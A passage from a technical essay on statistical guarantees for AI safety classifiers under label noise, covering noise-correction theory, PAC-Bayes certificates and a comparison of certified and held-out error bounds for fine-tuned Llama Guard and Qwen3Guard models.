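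(|r₊ − ρ₊| + |r₋ − ρ₋|) / (1 − r₊ − r₋)

to the bound on true risk. The term doesn't contain n, so only better knowledge of the rates can shrink it, for instance from an audit sample.

Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless describe their methods as fairly robust to errors in the assumed noise rates. They set both true rates to the same value, gave the learner rates that were off by 10 to 40 percentage points, and found that accuracy mostly changed little. If the assumed rates are wrong but still equal, the corrected loss for right and wrong verdicts is just the ordinary loss rescaled and shifted, so the same classifier minimises both. Training may therefore still find a good classifier when the rates are too inaccurate to give a usable estimate of the true risk.

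### Finding the rates in the noisy data

Under class-conditional noise, the probability that an item carries the label "harmful" depends on the item only through its probability of being harmful:

P[labelled harmful | x] = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · P[truly harmful | x].

If the data include some items that are certainly acceptable and some that are certainly harmful, called anchor points, the probability that an item is labelled harmful ranges from ρ₋ to 1 − ρ₊. Its minimum and maximum then give both error rates. Without anchor points, the rates are ambiguous. Probabilities between 10% and 70% could come from clear-cut items with ρ₋ = 10% and ρ₊ = 30%, or from perfect labels on items that are uncertain given the classifier's inputs. Scott, Blanchard and Handy rely on a weaker condition called mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither the distribution of harmful items nor that of acceptable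 items be a mixture containing the other.

If a policy settles every case, every item is in principle an anchor point. In practice, the labelling probability on the left-hand side of the equation is hard to obtain. Most texts appear once, with one label, so a developer has to take this probability from a trained model. A network that has memorised its labels will output probabilities near 0 and 1, which would suggest that the labels have no noise. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) notes that real data often lack known anchor points, and that some methods use the items with the most confident predictions instead.

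Their own method uses disagreement between annotators instead. It assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, that they all share one symmetric table of error probabilities, and that the developer knows how common each class is. With two labels, symmetry means that annotators have the same error rate, η, for both classes. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2η(1 − η). If they disagree on 18% of items, η is 10%.

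This estimate depends on the annotators making errors independently. Suppose instead that each is wrong on 10% of items, but that half of those are items both always get wrong. They then disagree on only 9.5% of items, and the same calculation puts η at 5% because the shared errors never produce a disagreement.

### Noise that depends on the item

The Massart condition lets the flip probability vary from item to item, as long as it never exceeds some limit η_max below one half. The true label is then always the likelier one. On an item with flip probability η(x), a wrong verdict disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x) and a right verdict with probability η(x). Each mistake therefore adds at least 1 − 2η_max to the observed risk, which gives

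R ≤ (R′ − η) / (1 − 2η_max).

With an average label-error rate of 5% and an observed risk of 7%, this bound is 2.5% if η_max is 10%. It rises to 10% if η_max is 40%, little better than the additive bound of 12%. Learning under Massart noise is also computationally hard, according to *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* (Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025), which describes progress mainly where the distribution of items has a known structure.

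A labelling model that always gives the same verdict on the same text breaks the condition wherever it errs, because the flip probability there is 1. Sampling several verdicts from the model and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily help. With three independent verdicts, voting lowers the error rate from 30% to 22% on prompts where a single verdict is usually right, but raises it from 70% to 78% on prompts where a single verdict is usually wrong.

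In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) work out what is possible when some items violate the condition. They define an item's relative signal strength as a measure of how clearly the noisy labels indicate the right answer. When there are two labels and the policy settles which one is correct, the strength equals 1 minus twice the flip probability, or zero once the flip probability reaches one half. A flip probability of 10% gives a strength of 0.8, and 45% gives 0.1.

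Suppose that the strength exceeds κ on all but a share s of items. Zhu and colleagues studied the learner that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements. If the class contains the best predictor of the noisy labels, this learner's expected true risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

s + (a term of the order of (1/κ) · √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors),

where V is the multiclass counterpart of the VC dimension. They also proved a lower limit. For every learner that sees only noisy labels, some problem of this kind pushes the excess to at least

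s/2 + (a term of the order of (1/κ) · √(1/n)).

No amount of data removes the first term, because most labels on the items without signal are wrong, but the same labels could have come from a different policy under which they are right. The two limits differ by a factor of two because, in the problems used for the lower limit, the learner knows which items have no signal and can guess at random on them.

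For a deterministic labelling model, s equals η. A learner that can express the model's rule will copy it and end with a true risk near η. If the rule is too complicated for the learner's hypothesis class, this result doesn't apply, but the limit of 2η for fixed verdicts under agnostic noise still does.

### Correcting for noise or ignoring it

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring noise is nearly optimal, whereas Natarajan and colleagues built a correction for it. Much of this conflict comes from different assumptions about what information the learner has. The optimality result concerns the worst case over all problems with a given signal strength, and it assumes the learner has no further information. A learner that is also given ρ₊ and ρ₋ can rule out many of those problems.

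The case for correction is strongest when the classifier cannot be certain from what it sees, as when it must score a response after one sentence. Natarajan and colleagues showed that the classifier with the lowest observed risk flags an item only when its probability of being harmful exceeds

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With clean labels the threshold is 50%. With ρ₊ at 30% and ρ₋ at 10%, it rises to 67%, so a learner that ignores the noise passes items that are 60% likely to be harmful. If labellers miss more than half of all harms at random and raise no false alarms, the threshold exceeds 100% and the learner flags nothing. Weighting the two kinds of disagreement differently corrects the threshold. For the 30% and 10% noise rates, weights of 0.6 for disagreements with "harmful" labels and 0.4 for disagreements with "acceptable" labels restore it to 50%.

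The case for ignoring label noise is strongest when every item is either certainly harmful or certainly acceptable, because any threshold strictly between 0 and 100% then gives the same verdicts. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in this case, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when the true label is the one most likely to be recorded for every item. With two labels, this allows any error rate below one half, even if the rate differs between classes and between items. If there is no limit on how ambiguous items can be, the best classifier is guaranteed to stay the same only if the noise is symmetric at each item, meaning that either label is equally likely to be flipped, though the rate may still vary between items.

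These theorems describe a learner that minimises its number of disagreements with the labels, but classifiers used in practice minimise smoother losses. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a result that even mild uniform noise can leave simple models, typically linear ones, close to random guessing. Zhu and colleagues concede that large networks trained end to end overfit noisy labels, and that specialised methods often beat plain training by a wide margin.

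Their remedy is to take features from a model trained without the noisy labels and fit only a linear classifier on top. They tested it on photographs with real crowdsourced labels, using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. It beat four leading noise-handling methods on five of six sets of labels, with 83.2% accuracy against 73.8% for the best rival on the hundred-class set. On the sixth, where 40% of labels were wrong, it scored 95.7% against 96.3% for the best rival. They estimate that wrong labels outweighed right ones on at most 4% of those images. They say the method's accuracy depends on the quality of the features, so part of its advantage probably comes from DINOv2. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be a linear layer on a language model's frozen representations, but crowd workers' errors on photographs are a poor guide to an LLM labeller's errors.

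Theory for fine-tuned language models also supports ignoring noise under certain conditions. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies training on pairs of responses, where a label records which response is better. If flips are independent, ordinary training keeps the true risk near zero until the noise rate comes close to one half. The gap between that noise rate and one half shrinks as √(ln N / N) for N pairs. The proof assumes that the model's internal representations form two well-separated clusters and that training stops after a limited number of steps. The amount of data needed rises sharply as the clusters overlap more. The paper's second noise model makes flips more likely when the two responses are close in quality, but their probability never exceeds one half. Neither noise model therefore covers a labeller with a consistent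 bias.

*The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for deep networks. It splits the excess risk into the error from finite data and the error from the network's limited ability to represent the best classifier. The samples can be dependent, as long as the dependence fades along the sequence.

*High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) keeps the form of Natarajan and colleagues' correction but treats its two rates as parameters to optimise. This makes sense because the correction with the true rates is unbiased but adds variance. However, a developer who picks the parameters by agreement with held-out noisy labels will tend to select the classifier with the shifted threshold.

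On this evidence, a developer can reasonably ignore the noise when choosing a safety classifier if the features are good, the cases are clear and every kind of item gets the right label more often than not. But the developer still needs η, or ρ₊ and ρ₋, to estimate the classifier's true risk.

### Knowing only how accurate each labeller is

Developers often combine several crude labellers, such as keyword rules and older classifiers, each covering only part of the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that these labellers' errors lack the structure that noise models require. The usual methods for combining labellers assume that their errors are independent given the true label, which is hard to check. Agrawal and colleagues instead require only an upper limit on each labeller's error rate over the items it labels. The learner then looks for the simplest classifier whose rate of disagreement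 with each labeller stays within that labeller's limit.

A version of the additive bound applies to each labeller. If a labeller errs on at most 10% of its items and the classifier disagrees with it on at most 10%, the classifier errs on at most 20% of those items. Conflicts between labellers allow a tighter bound. Suppose a keyword rule marks 30% of traffic as harmful and a list of trusted topics marks 60% as acceptable, with an overlap of 10%, so together they cover 80%. The rule is wrong on 20% of its items and the list on 10%, each amounting to 6% of traffic. Adding the two separate bounds gives a possible error on 24% of traffic, or 30% of the traffic they cover.

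In the overlap, though, any verdict contradicts exactly one of the two labellers. The classifier may contradict them on 12% of traffic in total, and the overlap accounts for 10 points of that, leaving 2 points elsewhere. The true labels also contradict the labellers on 12% of traffic, so they too have only 2 points outside the overlap. The classifier can therefore be wrong on at most 4% of traffic outside the overlap. Even if it is wrong on the whole overlap, its error is at most 14% of traffic, or 17.5% of the covered part. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general form of this result, which requires no assumption about how the labellers' errors relate to one another. The guarantee is still too weak for a safety filter.

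The method does better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on eight text-classification data sets, estimating the error limits from 100 correctly labelled items. It had a better average rank than a majority vote and two other ways of combining labellers. On a set of YouTube comments it reached 90.2%, about the same as training on the full set of correct labels (89.7%) and well above majority vote (82.2%). On film reviews, majority vote was better, at 75.7% against 72.5%. Training on the full set of correct labels was still best overall. Accuracy declined gradually when the team added random errors to the limits, but the guarantee holds only if every limit is at least as high as the labeller's real error rate.

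## PAC-Bayes bounds when some labels are wrong

The noise formulas convert observed risk into true risk, but a developer first needs a bound on the observed risk. A PAC-Bayes bound can provide one even for a large network, because the bound's penalty is small if training changed the classifier only slightly. Wrong labels usually weaken the bound, but some kinds of label error give a bad classifier a low observed risk.

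### Prior, posterior and divergence

The prior, P, is a probability distribution over classifiers that we fix before seeing the sample. The posterior, Q, is another distribution over classifiers, which may depend on the sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from Bayes' rule, and P need not represent anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

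The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q.

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when the posterior Q equals the prior P, and it grows as Q concentrates on classifiers with low probability under P. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). For a classifier with a prior probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. If P is uniform over K classifiers, the divergence is ln K, the main term in the penalty for a finite class.

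When Q covers many classifiers, the guarantee applies to their average risk. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) give each weight of an image classifier a bell-shaped distribution and estimate the average error from 150,000 sampled networks. Lamb and colleagues put all the probability on one classifier, because safety systems typically deploy a single fixed one.

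### The Seeger–Langford bound

Write r̂ for the error on a sample of n independent items. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

kl(r̂ ‖ R′) ≤ c, where c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n)) / δ)) / n.

The lower-case kl compares two error rates:

kl(a‖b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If a classifier errs on a share b of new items, the chance that it errs on a smaller share a, or less, of n sampled items is at most exp(−n · kl(a‖b)). A large value of kl thus means that the sample result would have been very unlikely. The bound excludes every observed risk that would make the sample result too unlikely, and the certificate is the largest observed risk that remains. It has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

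The KL term on the right-hand side accounts for the search among classifiers during training. The logarithm accounts for the confidence level and for the bound holding for all posteriors at once.

García-Pérez and colleagues prove a looser version that is easier to read:

R′ ≤ r̂ + c + √(2 · r̂ · c).

When the sample error r̂ is zero, the square-root term is also zero and the penalty is at most c, which shrinks roughly as 1/n. Once r̂ exceeds c/2, the square-root term is the larger part of the penalty, and it shrinks only as 1/√n.

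### From bits to a penalty

One useful prior favours classifiers with short descriptions. Given a fixed decoder that turns bit strings into classifiers, it assigns a classifier with a b-bit code a prior probability of 2^(−b). These probabilities sum to at most 1 as long as no code begins another. The divergence for a single classifier is then at most b · ln 2, so each bit adds 0.693 nats to the penalty. Lamb and colleagues base their prior on the shortest possible code, whose length nobody can compute, but the length of any valid code is an upper limit on it.

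The decoder can contain an entire pretrained model, provided that the choice of model didn't depend on the sample. The description then only has to include the changes made to that model. Lamb and colleagues describe ways to adapt Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. The smallest adaptation trains one number for each of the model's 32 layers. After training, they round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. That takes two bits per layer and 16 bits for the scale, or 80 bits in all.

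The decoder also has to know where the code ends. Stating the length in a standard format called the Elias delta code takes 11 more bits, which brings the total to 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. With 1,344 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm adds 7.0 nats, so

c = (63.1 + 7.0) / 1,344 = 0.052.

The certificate is 5.1% if the classifier makes no errors on the sample and 24.9% if it disagrees with 12% of the labels. The looser formula would give 28% in the second case, so the exact value is worth computing.

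The developer may choose among several versions after seeing the data, but the description must record the choice. Picking the best of eight versions adds three bits, which raises the certificate at zero sample error by about 0.15 percentage points. A long description raises it much more. Without the logarithm, the certificate at zero sample error is 1 − 2^(−b/n), so a classifier whose description has as many bits as there are examples gets a certificate of 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

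### The cost of random label errors

Suppose the label noise is uniform and the 80-bit classifier classifies every item correctly. It disagrees with every wrong label, so its sample error is about η. The table shows what a developer could guarantee for this perfect classifier with 1,344 examples. The last two columns bound the true risk, first with no assumption about the label errors and then with the formula for uniform noise, (R′ − η) / (1 − 2η).

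| Label-error rate | Certificate for observed risk | Adding η | Assuming uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 15.2% | 20.2% | 11.3% |
| 12% | 24.9% | 36.9% | 17.0% |

No classifier can reduce its sample error below a certain level without memorising the wrong labels. Wrong labels also increase the penalty, from 5.1 points when all labels are clean to 12.9 points when 12% are wrong. The square-root term causes most of this increase. When c is 0.052, that term becomes the larger part of the penalty at a sample error of only 2.6%.

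More data reduces the penalty by a much smaller factor when labels are noisy. Increasing the number of examples from 1,344 to 134,400 cuts the penalty from 5.1 points to 0.05 when all labels are correct, but only from 12.9 points to 1.1 when 12% are wrong.

A certificate bounds only the observed risk, so η must be added to bound the true risk. This holds for other losses too. A lemma in *From Ambiguity to Action* (2026) shows that, for any fixed predictor, the true risk and the risk measured on machine-made labels differ by at most the average label error times a constant, which is the most the loss can change per unit of label error. The constant is 1 for the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the label, so η must also be added to a certificate for that score.

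*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* describes how to estimate an upper limit on η from a separate set of examples when the noise is uniform. The additive bound can use this limit, but the result then relies on the noise being uniform, which the bound does not otherwise assume.

### Errors that a classifier learns

A large network can reduce its sample error by memorising wrong labels, but this lengthens its description. If errors strike at random, a classifier that reproduces all of them must contain the information about where they are. On average, this takes at least n · H(η) bits, where

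H(η) = −η · log₂ η − (1 − η) · log₂(1 − η)

is the binary entropy. For 1,344 examples and an error rate of 12%, this is about 710 bits. Even with no sample error left, the certificate is then at least 32%, compared with 25% for the 80-bit classifier that ignores the wrong labels. The penalty thus does its job with random errors, because memorising them costs more than it gains.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Noise Boosts DNN Generalization under Label Noise*, argue similarly using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Averaged over samples, the divergence is at least the mutual information between the trained weights and the training data. They split this mutual information into information about the items and information about the labels given the items. Memorised label errors increase the second part. The best prior would make the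 average divergence equal to the mutual information, but finding it requires knowing what training would produce on every sample that could have been drawn. We can therefore use the argument to understand why label noise loosens the bound, but not to certify a particular classifier.

A classifier needs far fewer bits to fit systematic errors than random ones. Suppose that 12% of the labels are wrong because the labeller marks every harmful request inside a piece of fiction as acceptable, and that a classifier can learn this rule with 20 extra bits. It then agrees with every label in the sample and gets a certificate of 6%, although its true risk is 12%. With random errors at the same rate, a classifier that is always right gets 25%. The worse classifier therefore has a much lower certificate than the better one. Both certificates are valid bounds on observed risk, and adding the error rate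 η to the 6% gives 18%, which covers the true risk.

The rule may not add any bits to the description. If the base model already failed to recognise harmful requests in fiction before the adaptation, the decoder contains this mistake. This could easily happen when the same LLM labelled both the base model's training data and the new sample.

### Choosing a classifier by its description length

Description length can also guide the choice of a classifier, with worse results. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analyse a learner that picks the posterior with the smallest value of

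n · H(r̂) + λ · KL(Q‖P),

with both terms in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the sample errors. The second is the complexity of the classifier, multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses. At λ = 1 the learner minimises the total description length of classifier and errors. They prove that this is equivalent to a Bayesian method that assumes uniform noise and estimates its rate from the data.

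With λ = 1, learning from noisy labels can fail however much data there is. The proof uses one good classifier with a short description and an infinite list of worse ones whose mistakes are independent. Suppose the good classifier disagrees with 10% of labels and each of the others with 25%. Listing the good classifier's errors takes H(10%) = 0.47 bits per example. Each of the others has a 0.75ⁿ chance of matching all n labels, so among about (4/3)ⁿ of them, one probably will. Stating its position in the list takes only log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits per example, so the learner prefers it, even though it is wrong on 25% of new labels.

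In general, let L* be the observed risk of a good posterior with a limited divergence from the prior. With unlimited data and λ = 1, the learner's observed risk in the worst case is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)),

which is 28% when L* is 10%. The theorem gives the exact worst case for every fixed λ. At λ = 5, its formula puts the limit at about 12%. To reach L* itself, λ must grow with the sample, but more slowly than n / log n. The learner's excess observed risk is at most of the order of

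(1 / (1 − 2L*)) · (1/λ + λ · (KL + log n) / n + √(log³ n / n)),

where KL is the divergence of the good posterior from the prior. A value of λ near √(n / (KL + log n)) balances the first two terms. For a good classifier with a 91-bit code, that is about 4 with 1,344 examples and about 35 with 134,400. If λ grows faster than n, the learner barely moves from its prior.

A developer who chooses the classifier with the lowest certificate avoids the problem. In the example, the lucky classifier makes no errors on the sample but needs 0.42 bits of description per example, so its certificate stays near 25% as the sample grows. The good classifier's certificate falls towards 10%.

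These theorems are useful mainly as a reason to weight complexity more heavily than a plain description-length argument suggests. They don't provide a certificate by themselves. The formula for the limit requires L*, which nobody knows for real data, and it describes a worst case that a real labeller may not resemble. The finite-sample versions contain a constant that the paper doesn't specify. All the risks are observed risks, so η would still have to be added.

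### Starting from the correct labels

Xu, Deng and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound directly on the true risk. Their work builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes. Divide the n training examples into those with correct labels, n_s in number, and a share α with wrong ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

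true risk ≤ M / (1 − α) + 1 / ((1 − α) · √n_s) + √(X / (n_s − 1)).

M is the highest loss that any weights within distance ρ of the trained ones have on the full sample, including its wrong labels. X grows with the number of parameters, k. Its main term is about (k/4) · ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

The proof applies a standard PAC-Bayes bound to only the correctly labelled examples. Their average loss is at most the full sample's average divided by 1 − α, because the loss on the mislabelled examples is never negative. Noise therefore multiplies the sample error in the bound by 1/(1 − α). With 12% of labels wrong and M at 12%, the first term is 13.6%, whereas adding η to the sample error would give 24%.

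This improvement depends on the assumption that the correctly labelled examples are a random sample of the traffic the classifier will face. Class-conditional noise alone violates this assumption. If labellers miss 30% of harmful items and raise no false alarms, harmful items make up a smaller share of the correctly labelled examples than of the traffic. The paper's own noise model gives each item its own flip probability, partly to represent ambiguous or hard items. If hard items are mislabelled more often, the correctly labelled examples are easier on average than the traffic.

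When label errors are systematic, the bound's conclusion can be false. Suppose again that the labeller marks all harmful requests inside fiction as safe and that a classifier copies it. The loss on the full sample is then zero. If it stays zero under small changes to the weights, the right-hand side of the bound tends to zero as the sample grows, even though the true risk stays at 12%.

Xu and colleagues' training method adjusts SAM's changes to the weights to offset the influence of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 79.7% with plain SAM to 92.7% when the noise was uniform and 40% of labels were wrong. When 60% were wrong and the errors depended on the image, it reached only 70.7%, against 95.0% for the best method that selects or corrects examples. These accuracy results don't test the bound.

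Nobody can tell which examples have correct labels, but the formula requires only their number, which an audit sample could estimate. M is harder to obtain, because a search over nearby weights may miss the worst ones and underestimate M. The bound would be useless for a large network anyway. Risk can't exceed 1, but with eight billion trained parameters and a million correctly labelled examples, the last term can reach 37, even on the optimistic assumption that ‖w‖ is no larger than ρ.

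The formula can give a bound below 100% for an adaptation with 32 trained parameters. With 1,344 examples, 12% of them wrongly labelled, and M equal to 12%, the bound is at least 32%. The Seeger–Langford certificate for the 80-bit classifier, corrected for uniform noise, gives 17% at the same sample error. The older Seeger–Langford bound is therefore the better choice when the label errors are uniform.

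## Certificates computed for working safety classifiers

Lamb and colleagues computed PAC-Bayes certificates for five safety classifiers. The lowest certificate guarantees that a classifier will disagree with at most 16.9% of new labels drawn from its benchmark. If a tenth of those labels are wrong, the same certificate limits the classifier's true risk to either 26.9% or 8.6%, depending on what one assumes about the labelling errors.

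### Five classifiers and four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion) each on four benchmarks, then rounded the changes from fine-tuning and compressed them into a short code. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which allows the same examples to be used for training the classifier and for measuring the sample error in the certificate.

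Each benchmark has its own rule for turning annotations into one label:

- Egida has 792 examples of how ten open models responded to jailbreak attempts. Five annotators vote on each response.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,344 prompts without responses. A prompt counts as harmful if any of eight flags is set.
- Aegis has 28,984 conversations. A conversation counts as harmful if either the prompt or the response does, so a model's refusal of a harmful request still gets the label "harmful".
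- BeaverTails has 300,567 question-and-answer pairs. The label concerns only the answer, which comes from a model called Alpaca-7B.

The study compares several ways of adapting a classifier. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune LLMs with less compute, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix and trains only those two. LoRA-XS trains a much smaller matrix and takes everything else from the original weights. LoRA-GT, which Lamb and colleagues introduce, trains between one and four numbers per layer. The method it builds on stores a separate 16-bit scale for each layer. For the larger Llama Guard, those scales use 512 of the 576 bits in the shortest code. LoRA-GT shares one scale across all layers, which cuts the code to the 80 bits used in the previous section's examples.

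Coarser rounding shortens the code but makes the classifier less accurate. Rounding LoRA-GT's numbers to two bits raised training error by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 points at four bits. Two bits still gave lower certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, where each bit of code adds more to the penalty, while four bits gave lower ones on the two large benchmarks.

### Certificates beside test error

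The table gives the range across the five classifiers. All certificates hold at 95% confidence, and the test errors come from examples held out from training.

| Benchmark | LoRA, test error | LoRA-XS, test error | LoRA-XS, certificate | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 8.7–11.2% | 13.8–16.3% | 96.1–99.6% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8.0–11.6% | 10.4–25.0% | 88.5–96.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
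| Aegis | 10.6–11.8% | 13.8–18.5% | 31.5–39.7% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0–14.6% | 16.0–18.3% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA had the lowest test errors, but it has no certificate column because its reported certificate was 100% in every case. Even on BeaverTails, its codes were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long, or at least 2.7 bits per training example.

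For LoRA-GT, the certificates are 19 to 24 points above the test error on Egida but only 0.6 to 1.8 points above it on BeaverTails. BeaverTails has 300,000 examples, so a short code adds almost nothing to the penalty. Nearly all of the BeaverTails certificate comes from disagreement with the labels, so collecting more data of the same kind would hardly lower it.

Lamb and colleagues describe LoRA-GT's loss of accuracy as generally slight, and on BeaverTails it was between 2.1 and 6.7 points. But on Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard's test error rose from 8.7% with ordinary LoRA to 16.8% with LoRA-GT, and on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard's rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the loss came from training so few numbers and was present before any rounding.

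The study concludes that the complexity of the adaptation affects the certificate more than the size of the base model. This fits both the comparison between adaptation methods and the small difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard's certificates on BeaverTails (17.4% and 16.9%). But once the code is short and the data plentiful, accuracy matters most. With LoRA-GT on BeaverTails, the smaller Llama Guard was the least accurate of the five classifiers and had the highest certificate, at 22.6%.

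Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score. LoRA-GT's certificates for it range from 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and from 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. A classifier that gives every item a 50% chance of being harmful scores 0.25, so the Egida certificates don't rule out that LoRA-GT scores worse than that.

### From benchmark labels to true risk

The study treats each benchmark's labels as correct, so its certificates bound only observed risk, and its test errors also measure disagreement with labels that may be wrong. The table converts the lowest certificates for BeaverTails and Egida into bounds on true risk at several assumed label-error rates η, either by adding η or by using the formula for uniform noise.

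| Assumed label-error rate | BeaverTails, adding η | BeaverTails, uniform noise | Egida, adding η | Egida, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 13.2% | 41.0% | 34.4% |
| 10% | 26.9% | 8.6% | 46.0% | 32.5% |
| 15% | 31.9% | 2.7% | 51.0% | 30.0% |

As the assumed error rate rises, one bound gets worse and the other gets better. The difference comes from s, the share of wrong labels on new items that the classifier repeats. In terms of s, the earlier formula for true risk becomes

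R = R′ − η + 2sη.

With an observed risk of 16.9% and a label-error rate of 10%, the true risk is 6.9% if the classifier repeats none of the wrong labels, 16.9% if it repeats half of them and 26.9% if it repeats them all.

Under uniform noise, the classifier's mistakes are independent of the label errors, so s, the share of wrong labels it repeats, equals its true risk of 8.6%. If the label errors follow a pattern, s can be much higher. The certificate would be 16.9% in all of these cases. Estimating s requires finding the wrong labels and checking whether the classifier repeats them.

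The study's results contradict the table's assumption of uniform label noise at 15%. Under that assumption, every classifier disagrees with at least 15% of new labels. The larger Llama Guard, trained with ordinary LoRA, disagreed with only 14.0% of the labels on the 33,396 test examples of BeaverTails. That is about five standard errors below 15%, too far to be chance. Either the label-error rate is lower than 15% or the classifier can predict some of the errors, and in both cases the 2.7% bound is unjustified.

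After ordinary LoRA, all five classifiers had test errors within 0.6 points of each other on BeaverTails, though the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. This could be because some labels are too inconsistent for any classifier to predict, or because all five classifiers get the same difficult answers wrong. The benchmark's labels alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

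### Testing on held-out examples

A developer can instead keep some labelled examples out of training and count the classifier's errors on them. If the classifier makes k errors on m such examples, the bound is the highest risk at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of at least δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) describes this binomial bound as tight among test-set bounds for right-or-wrong verdicts. The bound doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained or how long its description is.

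Lamb and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a PAC-Bayes certificate to a held-out bound. First, held-out examples can't be used for training, which matters when safety labels are scarce. Second, a held-out bound gives two classifiers with the same error the same guarantee, even if one has a description a thousand times longer, so it can't explain why some adaptations generalise better. The second reason matters for research, but a developer who only wants a low and valid number benefits from a bound that ignores description length, because ordinary LoRA then gets a useful guarantee too.

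To compare the PAC-Bayes certificate with the held-out bound, the team held back between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. With very few held-out examples, the PAC-Bayes certificate was up to 27 points lower on Egida and 24 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the lower of the two when about 10% of the data was held out on these two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

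Ten percent of the data is 79 examples for Egida and 134 for OpenAI Moderation, and 1% of Aegis is 290. Almost all developers could spare that many. The comparison also used the Chernoff bound, an approximation that is looser than the binomial bound. If a classifier made 13 errors on 79 examples, the Chernoff bound would be 28% and the binomial bound 25%. Both are below LoRA-GT's lowest certificate on Egida, which is 36.0%.

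Because the study has separate test sets, its published test errors are enough to calculate held-out bounds for the classifiers themselves. The table gives these bounds for the largest Qwen3Guard at 95% confidence. The published errors are rounded, so the last digit is approximate. Lamb and colleagues report ordinary LoRA at its lowest test error, so the last column allows for choosing the best of six versions.

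| Benchmark | Test examples | LoRA-GT, PAC-Bayes certificate | LoRA-GT, held-out bound | LoRA, held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 36.0% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 26.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Aegis | 1,925 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 16.9% | 16.5% | 14.6% |

On every benchmark, the held-out bound for ordinary LoRA is lower than either bound for LoRA-GT. The comparison slightly favours the held-out bounds because they use labelled examples that the certificates do not. But moving Egida's 196 test examples into the training set would lower its certificate only to about 34%, assuming the error on the sample stayed near the test error.

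Foong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with much smaller samples. On synthetic problems with 30 to 60 examples, they optimised the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound to get the lowest PAC-Bayes bounds they could. These bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial bound gave better guarantees. They cite two earlier studies that also favour test sets, one of which used data sets of about 145 examples.

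Choosing a classifier by its certificate can also result in a higher error. For the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues picked one of nine LoRA-GT versions, either by the lowest certificate or by the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. Average test error across the four benchmarks was similar, at 21.7% and 20.9% respectively. On Egida, however, the version chosen by certificate had a test error of 20.4% and a certificate of 39.4%, while the version chosen by held-out error had a test error of 16.8% and a certificate of 56.8%.

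*Bound to Disagree* (2026) presents a method for certifying a classifier such as ordinary LoRA without holding out labels. The method trains a second, simpler classifier that has a good certificate, then measures how often the two disagree on unlabelled data. Their risks can differ by at most this disagreement rate. For example, if an ordinary LoRA classifier disagreed with LoRA-GT on 5% of items, a certificate of 16.9% for LoRA-GT would give a bound of 21.9% for ordinary LoRA, before allowing for sampling error in the 5%. That bound is much better than 100%, but a held-out test on BeaverTails gives 14.6%.

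### Missed harm

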